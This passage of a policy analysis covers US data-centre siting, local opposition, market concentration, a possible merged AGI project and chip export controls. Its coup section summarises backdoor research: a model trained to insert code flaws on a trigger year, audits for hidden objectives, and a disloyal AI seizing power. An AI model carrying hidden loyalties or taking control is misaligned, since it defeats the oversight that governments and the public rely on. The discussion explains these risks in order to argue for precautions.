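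Neither the White House nor the Treasury appears to have published a proposal by the end of November. *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) found that the White House repeated the remarks in a summary of the briefing but set out no policy, so for now the tax reflects Trump's mood more than American policy. In a CBS News interview on 29 November (*Transcript*, 2026), Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, defended Nvidia's decision to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after he stepped down, and said that almost all of Nvidia's chips were going to big American data centres. That seems exaggerated, given Epoch AI's estimate of the American share since 2022, though the share of recent sales could be higher.

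A tax could also weaken security. If it applied only to American companies that build abroad, it might miss a campus like Abu Dhabi's, which G42 is building. American companies would then have a reason to supply only the chips and models and let foreign partners build and own the sites. That would reduce the American control that supporters of conditional siting want.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told CBS that there was room to discuss keeping the training of the most advanced models in America, but that most data centres provide cloud services and have to be near their customers. "You can't support Helsinki from New Jersey", he said. Smith has an interest in this, since Microsoft plans to invest $17.5 billion in India alone by 2029. His point about distance is stronger for video games than for chatbots. A signal in optical fibre needs at least about 65 milliseconds to travel from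 New Jersey to Helsinki and back, which hardly matters when a chatbot takes several seconds to write an answer. Laws that require companies to process data locally are a better reason to run AI models abroad.

### Power and consent at home

The main objection to building data centres at home is that many Americans don't want them. By 20 November, voters had favoured limits on data centres in 53 of 54 local ballot measures, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Some of these votes blocked particular projects, while others imposed restrictions or only recorded opposition. The count overstates national opposition because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised.

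Surveys avoid that problem and still show broad opposition. Fakti.bg's *Trump threatens ‘huge tax’ on data centers abroad* reports that about three quarters of voters in the Associated Press's election survey opposed a new data centre in their own community. In a separate poll, about six in ten Americans supported limiting the number of new data centres.

New York has imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres while it studies their effects, and 16 other states have considered similar measures, according to LB.ua's *Дональд Трамп пригрозив запровадити величезний податок для компаній* (2026). At least 100 municipalities have passed bans. Bragg (2026) reports in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* that Democrats who campaigned on AI policy unseated Republicans in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania is at the centre of the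 gas fields that Aschenbrenner was counting on, and Microsoft is building its giant site in Wisconsin.

Aschenbrenner was probably right that America has enough fuel. He also expected permits to be an obstacle, but thought a government convinced of the stakes could overcome it. In 2026 the president was convinced, but voters still elected people who had promised to slow construction.

The US Senate passed a bipartisan bill on 19 November to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. The bill would also make data centres pay for their energy and for upgrades to the larger transmission network. If the House agrees, this would address a common complaint that households pay for the industry's electricity through higher bills. But faster permits for power lines would not oblige towns to accept data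 centres.

Trump's answer is for towns to name their price. He said residents of one place get $10,000 each. Developers could afford this, since paying that much to 100,000 people would cost $1 billion, less than 3 per cent of the cost of a gigawatt of IT power at Abilene. But money may not win over people who object to the noise, the water use or AI itself, and each negotiation takes time.

Someone whose main concern is security might accept the delays of building in the United States. Local opposition can hold up a project for a year, but it doesn't lead to model weights being copied or chips being rented to China. The United States probably has time for such delays, because Huawei can't yet meet demand even in China. Waiting is harder for an individual developer, because its American rivals may find power abroad first.

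## The case that concentrated capability is a danger, and the case that it is safer

Keeping frontier clusters in the United States would put them under American law, but the same few companies would still control the best models. Some researchers think this control is the greater danger. They worry that a small group with very capable AI could overthrow a government, or that a few companies could lawfully gain so much power that no government could restrain them. Others think having only a few developers makes dangerous AI manageable, because officials can guard and inspect three laboratories far more easily than thirty.

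### How a small group could seize power

The most detailed argument about coups comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published. It rests on roughly four premises:

1. Seizing power and keeping it takes many people's cooperation.
2. AI will become able to do those people's work.
3. A few people will be able to make that AI serve them.
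4. Nobody else will be able to notice and stop them in time.

History supports the premise that seizing power requires cooperation. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to follow him and, afterwards, officials to run the country. Any of them can refuse or warn somebody. In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army, the KGB and the interior ministry all backed a coup, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

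It is less certain that AI can replace these people. A coup needs someone to occupy buildings and arrest opponents, which software can't do without robots or autonomous weapons. But armies may buy those anyway. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state trying to defend its position will almost inevitably produce drones and robots on a large scale. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.) A plotter would then only need to take control of machines the army already had.

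Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways to get that control. The simplest is for a head of state or a general to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. This takes no technical trick, because an army naturally wants machines that obey the chain of command, and someone has to build in any exceptions to that obedience.

Those exceptions are hard to write. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that an AI agent should owe loyalty to the person it works for and reasonable care to the public. If that person is a president and the duties conflict, the system has to judge within seconds whether an order is lawful, a decision that can take a court months. They would also require human approval for the most serious attacks, but they warn that people can end up clicking "accept" without thinking. An officer who approves hundreds of requests a day is a much weaker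 check than a soldier who has to fire on a crowd himself.

A legislature could forbid such systems, and probably would if someone proposed replacing the whole army at once. Forbidding them would be harder if the change came one department at a time, with a good reason for each step.

### Hidden loyalties

Insiders at a developer could also train a model to secretly serve them. The model would pass its tests, a government would install it, and it would later act for the insiders. If the model helped train its successors, it could pass this loyalty on to them.

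Experiments show that parts of this are possible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But this was a narrow response to a simple signal. A loyalty that guides a model through months of unfamiliar situations would be harder to plant, and would give auditors more opportunities to find it.

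Auditors have had some success. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, also mostly at Anthropic, four teams investigated a model without knowing what hidden objective it had. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. The sample is tiny and the model did little to hide its objective, but the result suggests that outsiders need deep access to audit a model. A customer who rents a model over the internet doesn't have that access, and neither does a host government whose data centre contains weights that only the developer can read.

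One proposal for preventing theft would make these audits harder. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could announce that they have hidden backdoors in their weights, so that anyone using a stolen model would risk attack. The announcement might be a bluff, but if it were true, an auditor would have to tell authorised backdoors from unauthorised ones, and would probably have to rely on the company's word.

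### Exclusive access and the size of the lead

The remaining route to a coup is for a few senior people at a developer or in government to keep the best AI to themselves. They could use it to plan strategy, break into computer systems, design weapons and persuade people until they had enough power to stage the coup. This route needs neither an obedient army nor a hidden loyalty, but it works only if their AI is far better than everyone else's, which depends on how big a lead one developer can get.

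Leads in AI have been short, but they could grow once AI does most of the research. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the overall gain were only tenfold, the developer would make ten years of progress in one year. A competitor six months behind would then be five years behind at today's pace of progress, although it could still reach the leader's current position in six months.

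AI researchers that think faster may not speed up research that much, because they also have to run experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Ten thousand AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. They would wait less if their developer had more chips, so a scaling plan could lengthen a developer's lead as much as clever software could.

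*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a speculative essay, contrasts a future in which one AI controls everything with a long period in which many AIs have roughly equal power. It points out that most discussion has assumed a single winner, sometimes without giving a reason. If power stays more even, exclusive access is much less dangerous. Systems openly loyal to a leader would still be dangerous, because a president could overpower his own parliament without having better AI than China or Google.

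A plotter would also have to trust the AI. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one reader suggested that if an AI seized a country and handed it to its master, that would at least show that developers had learned to control AI. Another replied that a human coup attempt would make it very easy for a disloyal AI to take power for itself, since the plotter couldn't use other people to keep it in check. So someone who fears losing control of AI has an additional reason to fear coups. The risk of betrayal might also deter a careful plotter, but people who attempt coups are not usually cautious.

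The argument is better as a reason for early precautions than as a prediction. The technical evidence for hidden loyalties comes from small experiments, and nobody knows how far ahead a developer could get. But the precautions have to be in place before a government depends on one supplier's AI, because by then it would struggle to replace it. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers audit for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside groups, and that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

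### Market power without a coup

Competition scholars worry about the same companies for more ordinary reasons. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) describe AI as a stack of layers, including chips, cloud services, models and applications, and find that several have few suppliers. They are concerned about distorted markets, weaker innovation, harm to users and concentrated private power.

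The economics of models make this likely. Training is very expensive and must be paid for before the first sale, but serving one more customer costs comparatively little. A developer with many customers can spread the training cost across them and so afford a bigger model. Customers also find it hard to leave. Narechania (2025), in *The AI Technology Stack*, notes that switching cloud providers can be difficult and costly, so a company that controls one layer of the stack can gain an advantage in the next.

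The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues in *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) that the industry's present course disenfranchises much of the public "whether or not the technology even works well". A landlord, employer or immigration agency can use a bad system against people who cannot refuse it or challenge its mistakes. *Artificial Power* also argues that large technology companies will benefit from the data centre boom even if the AI boom fails. The cloud companies would still own the buildings and could rent them to somebody else.

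Chip makers and cloud companies can hold a great deal of power even when AI developers compete fiercely. The leading developers spend most of their operating profits trying to keep up with each other, which monopolists don't usually do. Small developers sometimes do well too, as OLMo's result against Grok 4 showed. But much of this competition depends on shared suppliers. Brennan and colleagues observe that AI start-ups can't grow or reach customers without the largest companies' infrastructure. Even Anthropic rents a data centre from a competitor.

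The economic argument depends on much less capable AI than the coup argument does. With the technology they already have, companies can raise prices, lobby governments and use faulty software against people, and most of this is legal. The harm would build up slowly, and a later government could reverse at least some of it, whereas a coup might be permanent.

Their remedies differ as well. Equitable Growth's *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain* recommends subsidies for more chip factories, a public cloud service, and common technical standards to make switching easier. These measures could lower prices, but they wouldn't stop a developer from building a hidden loyalty into its model. A public cloud might even help a president who wanted his own AI. Even a perfect audit for hidden loyalties would not lower prices. Breaking up a dominant developer could help with both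 problems if the successors stayed independent and had similar capabilities.

Competition scholars mainly want more companies to be able to build and sell AI, while AI Now rejects the industry's pursuit of ever larger models. The scholars would see ten giant developers instead of five as an improvement, but AI Now would still object to what those developers were building.

### Why fewer developers might be safer

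More developers also means more places where something can go wrong. If each of *n* developers has an independent probability *p* of losing its model weights in a given year, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 10 per cent, that chance would be 96 per cent for thirty developers, 27 per cent for three and 10 per cent for one. The same formula applies to accidents in which a developer loses control of an AI. Developers share methods and suppliers, so their failures aren't independent, and the true differences are probably smaller.

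Going from thirty developers to three produces most of the reduction. Hendrycks and colleagues also prefer a few holders to one, but for different reasons. They argue that a technology should spread widely if it mainly helps defenders, and stay restricted if it mainly helps attackers cause catastrophes. They would restrict advanced AI for biology and for attacks on infrastructure, because an engineered virus can spread before anyone develops a vaccine, and power stations often run old software that their operators can't easily update.

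They would therefore treat AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that recorded every chip's location, and inspectors would check that the chips were still there. Chips could estimate their own location from signal delays and stop working if moved to a forbidden country. Developers would protect their model weights and check the identities of customers who wanted dangerous capabilities. These controls are much easier to apply to a few large developers and data centres, and most of them would not work on a model whose weights are free to download.

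Competition scholars dispute that concentration improves security. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023) lists threats to national security and resilience among the harms of monopoly. If a government uses one supplier for everything, a single fault or attack can disable it all. The two claims are compatible because having few suppliers reduces the chance that someone steals a dangerous model but increases the damage when a supplier breaks down.

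Restricting dangerous capabilities to approved users also helps create the exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors. As a partial answer, Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states could give each citizen a digital key to a portion of the country's compute, which only that person could use or rent out. People could then withhold compute as workers can now withhold labour. This would be a real check if the keys worked, but a government that controlled the data centres could cut the power or replace the system that checks the keys.

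Slowing down together should also be easier if there are fewer developers. Each developer fears that a competitor will overtake it if it spends another three months on safety tests. Three chief executives could more plausibly reach an agreement and monitor each other than thirty could, although competition law might limit what they could agree to without the government's help. If the developers merged into one company, they would not need an agreement.

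### What a merger of three developers would change

If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic pooled their compute in one project under the protection of the US government, the project would have about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. That is 2.6 times what OpenAI had. But compute for the most notable models has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate OpenAI would reach that amount alone in about eight months.

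Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most useful analysis of such a merger. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Forethought calls the essay a rough research note and concludes that nobody should be very confident that a single project would be good. Its best guess is that a single project would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power.

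#### Theft

The merged project would need one good security team instead of three, and that team would have more money and better help from intelligence agencies. With the illustrative figures above, the merged project would be safer than three separate ones if its yearly risk of theft stayed below 27 per cent. It would also be a more attractive target. Forethought expects the weights to become harder to steal but thieves to try harder, so the project would probably keep out criminals and small states more reliably than it would China.

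*Superintelligence Strategy* is even less hopeful about China, and considers it implausible that a developer's security could stop a superpower. It says that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that removing them would send much of that talent abroad. It proposes security that stops well-funded terrorists, a less demanding goal than the top security level on RAND's scale.

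The project would still need many buildings, because a merger wouldn't move the chips, many of which belong to cloud companies. Fewer versions of the best model might exist, but the project would have to copy the model's weights to every site that served users. The government could also demand better security from three separate developers without merging them. Forethought thinks this would probably be good enough, but admits that its writers aren't security experts.

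#### Racing

Competition between the three would stop, apart from rivalry between teams inside the project. Meta and SpaceXAI would remain as competitors, with a little over a third of the merged project's compute between them, so the project would still have some reason to hurry. It would also lose the benefits of competition, which currently gives developers reasons to find faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

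The effect on China is harder to predict. If pooling compute gave the United States a longer lead, the country could stop for safety work when AI was becoming dangerous without falling behind. But Forethought expects China to respond by speeding up its own programme. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, and politicians who had justified it as a way to beat China might find it hard to pause.

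Forethought recognises that it would be wrong about this if China lacked the compute to compete. Huawei's chip shortage makes that more likely. China could merge its developers in a few months, but it couldn't produce millions of advanced chips that quickly. China could still try to sabotage the American project.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want few holders of dangerous AI, but they reject a single American project because they expect it to provoke rivals. They describe a Manhattan Project for AI as a desert compound that satellites could easily see and missiles could easily hit. A rival that feared permanent domination, or feared that the Americans would lose control of the AI, would try to disable the project before it succeeded. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start with spying, then move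 to secret sabotage of training runs, open cyber attacks on cooling or power, and in the worst case strikes on data centres.

This standoff may not be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would probably slow the most advanced projects for a while rather than stop them, and that it risks military escalation. If developers became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only remaining threat, so excellent security at the merged project could reduce the risk of theft but raise the risk of a missile strike. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state has to know how close its rival is before it can decide whether to attack, and that progress in AI is hard to see from outside. A merger would at least be visible, but Beijing might take it as proof that the United States was attempting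 a breakthrough.

#### Abuse from inside

With three separate developers, a government can use one company's model to check another's, and a hidden loyalty in one company's model would not compromise every system. Each company also has to sell its good models fairly soon or lose customers to the other two. The merged project would face much less of this pressure. Forethought expects the merged project to be closer to the White House, because the president can give more attention to one project than to three.

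More developers mean more groups of insiders who might attempt a coup. If any developer could succeed alone, a merger would reduce the number of potential plotters, and staff from three former competitors might watch each other closely. But a rival with similar AI might be able to expose or resist a coup, whereas it couldn't undo a theft. Keeping developers separate therefore lowers the risk of a coup if they stay close in capability, but may raise it if one can pull far ahead.

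#### Oversight from outside

Inspectors would have an easier job in some ways, with one organisation to visit and one set of records to read. But fewer people outside the organisation would have the skills to understand the inspectors' findings or a reason to report them. The government would both protect and inspect the project, and would probably classify much of the work. Journalists, academics and foreign partners could then learn less about the project than they now learn from three companies that compete for publicity.

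Forethought suggests limiting such a project to the first, most expensive stage of training and to safety tests. It would have to share models close to the best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The proposal is weak because these limits would depend on policy. Today, a company that stops selling to the public loses money to its rivals, but a project without close rivals could abandon the rules and keep its position.

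Forethought also proposes a way to limit the leader's power without a merger. The leader would have to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips, so it grows faster than compute alone, which at its past rate takes about 20 months to grow tenfold. Competitors would therefore be less than 20 months behind. But every buyer would be another place to steal the weights from, and the rule would be dangerous if the models sold could help someone make a biological weapon.

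### Whether one project is inevitable

Some people who accept these objections still favour a merger because they think one will happen anyway and would be better planned early than improvised in a crisis. They expect that training will become too expensive for more than one developer, or that the government will take control for national security reasons.

Rising costs push towards fewer developers, but not necessarily to one. Forethought points out that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make money. A government can also get what it needs through contracts, as it does with makers of fighter jets. In late 2026 five American developers were still training models at or near the frontier. But if costs keep growing faster than revenue, some of them will have to stop or combine.

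A joint project of several countries could reduce the danger of one president controlling everything, because foreign governments with real votes could be a useful check. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours such a project and includes a draft treaty, though its writer calls it work in progress. But foreign partners would also bring more staff and sites to protect, and China might see a Western coalition as no less threatening than an American project. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that policymakers have shown less interest in an international project than in a national one.

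Several developers under strict security rules currently look safer than one merged project. The government can probably get much of the extra security a merged project would offer through regulation, and it can tighten the rules later if they fail. Splitting up a project that already had far better AI than everyone else would be much harder. Someone who thinks AI is quite likely to escape human control could reasonably disagree, because each additional developer would then be another chance of disaster. Forethought's writers put that risk below 10 per cent and say many others put it higher.

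### Questions of fact that divide the positions

People who disagree about foreign sites, partners and the number of developers often share the same values but expect different answers to these questions:

- How soon could China supply advanced chips to countries that the United States turns down?
- Do export controls still keep computing power from forbidden users once the chips are in a partner's data centre?
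- Can developers protect model weights at partner sites, and can several developers reach the security that one guarded project could?
- Do investors, cloud companies and host governments gain influence over a developer's safety decisions?
- Do host countries get AI that they can use for their own purposes?
- Will the leading developer pull away once AI does most AI research?
- Can outside auditors find a hidden loyalty, and will developers give them enough access to look?
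- Would China answer a merged American project with a faster programme, with sabotage, or with neither?

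## Whether export controls hold once chips are with partners

The US government has the most power over a chip before it ships. After delivery, the government depends on the new owner's honesty, on inspections and on the threat of refusing the next order. US rules increasingly cover what owners do with their chips, but the rules changed direction several times in 2025 and 2026. G42, which is building Stargate UAE, now buys chips under fewer published conditions than it did in 2025.

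### How a chip control works

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. BIS defines the items mainly by performance. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. (Nvidia advertises twice that speed, which assumes the chip can skip half the arithmetic.) The control also covers chips made abroad with American technology, including those TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan.

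The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts destinations into country groups. The most important here is Country Group D:5, the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries, or to supply a company headquartered in one of them, even at a site elsewhere. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that nobody may supply without a licence. End-use controls restrict exports for certain purposes, such as building missiles, whoever the buyer is.

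Each of these tests applies separately, so a trusted company in a friendly country can still need a licence because of what it plans to do with the chips. Later owners have obligations too, since BIS controls resale to another country and transfers within the same one. Many end-use controls apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, but under these regulations that includes being aware that the use is highly probable.

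BIS decides some applications case by case. For others it starts from a presumption of denial, which usually means no.

### From country caps to individual deals

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, tried to put the whole world under one system by dividing countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, and arms-embargoed countries could buy almost none. Each country in between, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India, had a cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, until the end of 2027. Small orders didn't count towards the cap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

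Companies that wanted more chips could apply for approval of their data centres. A company from a middle-tier country that met standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff could have bought the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s over two years. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster attribute the decision partly to protests from industry and partner countries. Nobody can know whether the caps would have worked. BIS would have had to count chips in well over a hundred countries, and it would have annoyed several friendly governments.

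Washington then negotiated country by country. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If each chip has a TPP of about 54,000, each company's limit is 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice the Diffusion Rule's cap for the whole UAE but well below what a vetted company could have bought. If the chips use as much power as those at OpenAI's Abilene site, 35,000 would draw about 95 MW, so G42's share would fill roughly half of the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, or somewhat more. Commerce made both approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements but didn't publish the details.

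The United States also loosened its policy towards China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The seller must show that the exports will not delay American customers' orders and that it ships no more than half as much of the product to China as it does to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

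Several of these conditions protect America's supply of chips rather than its security. The laboratory test shows that a chip performs no better than the seller claims, but it can't show how the buyer will use it. After delivery, the main safeguard is the buyer's own screening, and American officials can inspect a Chinese company only if Beijing agrees. BIS can still refuse any application, so the new policy alone doesn't mean that many chips have been shipped.

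The change applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. This difference is hard to justify on security grounds, because American inspectors can reach a data centre in Malaysia much more easily than one in Shenzhen.

### What the UAE rule allows

The July 2026 rule moved the UAE into a country group made up mostly of close American allies. BIS still requires a licence for advanced chips there, except when the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list, in the Federal Register, contains:

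- the UAE government's agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces
- G42 and Core42, G42's cloud computing company
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Anthropic isn't on the list, although Gulf funds have invested in it. It could ask to join, and the Commerce Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. MGX isn't on the list either, but BIS intends to look favourably on licence applications involving the fund. State-owned companies don't qualify as government agencies, so the oil company ADNOC would need its own approval to receive chips. The rule covers only the UAE, so Humain, a Saudi company, still needs licences.

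The rule sets no cap on the number of chips and no security standard for the data centres that receive them. An approved company doesn't have to show what kind of attacker its data centres can withstand, report how many chips it holds or admit inspectors. BIS refers to a May 2025 technology agreement between the two governments, which may contain conditions like these, but the exemption doesn't depend on them. It is also unclear from the rule what happened to the limits and reporting duties attached to G42's 35,000 chips.

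BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year as a result. Each would have been a chance to refuse a sale or attach conditions. In exchange, the UAE and its American partners get certainty, which matters for a campus that takes years to build. BIS justifies the change by citing the UAE's own export controls, its military ties with the United States and the presence of an American export control officer in the country.

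The rule limits the risk partly through an expiry date. G42 and Core42 lose their approval automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS expects them to have become "U.S. companies" by then but does not define the term. The approvals for the Emirati government and the American companies have no expiry date. Emirati investment in the United States gives officials a reason to renew. Critics will point to the stake that a firm backed by Sheikh Tahnoun reportedly bought in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

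Approval also doesn't override controls on end users and end uses, so G42 can receive chips without a licence but can't do whatever it likes with them. These controls became much more important in November, when BIS added one on renting chips out.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

For years, most lawyers thought a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could legally rent one. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. It repeated this advice in 2014, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, recounts. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's biggest importers of AI chips when Washington tightened its controls on sales to China. The National Law Review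 article attributes much of this to data centres built to serve Chinese customers.

The November 2026 rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. Separate sites count as one if they share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the requirement by splitting one cluster between two buildings. BIS reviews applications case by case.

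The threshold is small. The table uses National Law Review's estimates, which divide 12 million by the TPP of each product.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four cabinets of current hardware are therefore enough. Under guidance from May 2025, exporters were to look closely at data centres above 10 MW, but 223 B300s would draw only about 0.6 MW at Abilene's power use per chip.

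A Chinese company that rented slightly less computing power than the threshold could still train a strong model by 2024 standards, but nothing close to the frontier of 2026. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip about as fast as the H100 at the arithmetic used in training. A cluster of 758 chips would need about five months to repeat that run.

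Chinese companies could also rent a little computing power from each of many unrelated data centres, because the rule adds sites together only if they are linked. This would be a poor way to train a large model, since the chips have to exchange results constantly. It would work much better for running a finished model, because each site can serve different users independently.

#### Who has to check the customers

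The rule requires chip sellers to obtain a data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in China or another covered country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping. Nvidia and the server makers profit from every sale, so they are not neutral inspectors, but the presumption at least stops them from benefiting by not asking who the data centre's customers are.

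Sellers have to check more than the name on the contract. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the control also covers a customer from an unrestricted country who uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company. A seller in California would struggle to tell whether a small, well-funded company with a Singapore address is such a customer.

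A data centre operator that starts serving restricted customers above the threshold also needs its own licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. An operator that was already doing so before the rule has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if it wants to continue, or it may face restrictions on future supplies.

The rule makes an exception for chips that only run "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products or videos for each user. Bureau of Industry and Security officials don't consider these systems a comparable security threat. But the same chips can often recommend videos by day and train a language model at night. The rule forbids such mixed use under the exception, but enforcing this requires someone to detect it.

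#### The five countries and the American exemption

The same rule introduced the licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with its exemption for American companies. To use the exemption, exporters must file monthly reports listing each shipment's product, quantity, computing power, destination and users, according to National Law Review (2026).

The exemption applies only to the country licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that an American cloud company in Malaysia must still obey the limit on Chinese customers. This arrangement gives American operators an advantage over local ones but holds both to the same standard on renting. It also gives BIS a record of where the American operators' chips went. BIS will not have such a record for chips that G42 buys under the UAE exemption unless another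 agreement requires one.

The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that never leave the country have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent computing power in Virginia that the rule would stop it from renting in Malaysia. American authorities can at least search a data centre in Virginia and order its owner to cut off a customer.

The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, removing its tiers and caps, which BIS had never enforced, as well as the special approval for data centres and the licence requirement for model weights. American export law now controls the hardware at a partner's site more tightly than the models that run on it.

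#### Whether BIS can regulate renting

The rule may go further than the law allows. WilmerHale's lawyers point out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access to chips, but Congress did not pass it. If BIS needed that law to regulate remote access, it is unclear how it can do so without it.

BIS says it regulates the chip, not the service. It treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer within the country, which existing law covers. This stretches the meaning of "transfer" when a chip stays in the same rack with the same owner and only the customer changes. But an operator that needs Nvidia's next chips has little reason to challenge that interpretation in court.

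According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also maintains that an existing control on chips exported "for an entity" in China always covered a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of its computing power. This surprised many companies, and those that broke the requirement should now report themselves. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call BIS's assertions about earlier data centres contestable, which seems fair given the advice of 2009 and 2014. The claim gives the government leverage over operators that built mainly for Chinese customers, but it also gives every partner reason to think Washington may reinterpret its rules after the money is spent.

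The way the rule came about may weaken its enforcement. BIS has to enforce it and decide each licence under it, but announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale's lawyers see this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule at all.

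### Megaspeed

Whether or not Megaspeed broke the law, its case shows how slowly enforcement can work. American officials suspect the Singapore company, which operates data centres in Southeast Asia, of helping to move Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export rules. Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that the company has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

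On 23 November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were, or would become, involved in diverting advanced chips. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred. It did not have to, because officials can list a company on reasonable suspicion. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reported a day after the listing that the American and Singaporean investigations were both continuing.

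The American inquiry had begun in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS took another 17 months to list Megaspeed. During that time Nvidia's decision was voluntary and did not bind other suppliers, which generally needed no licence to send chips to Singapore or Malaysia unless they knew of a forbidden user or use.

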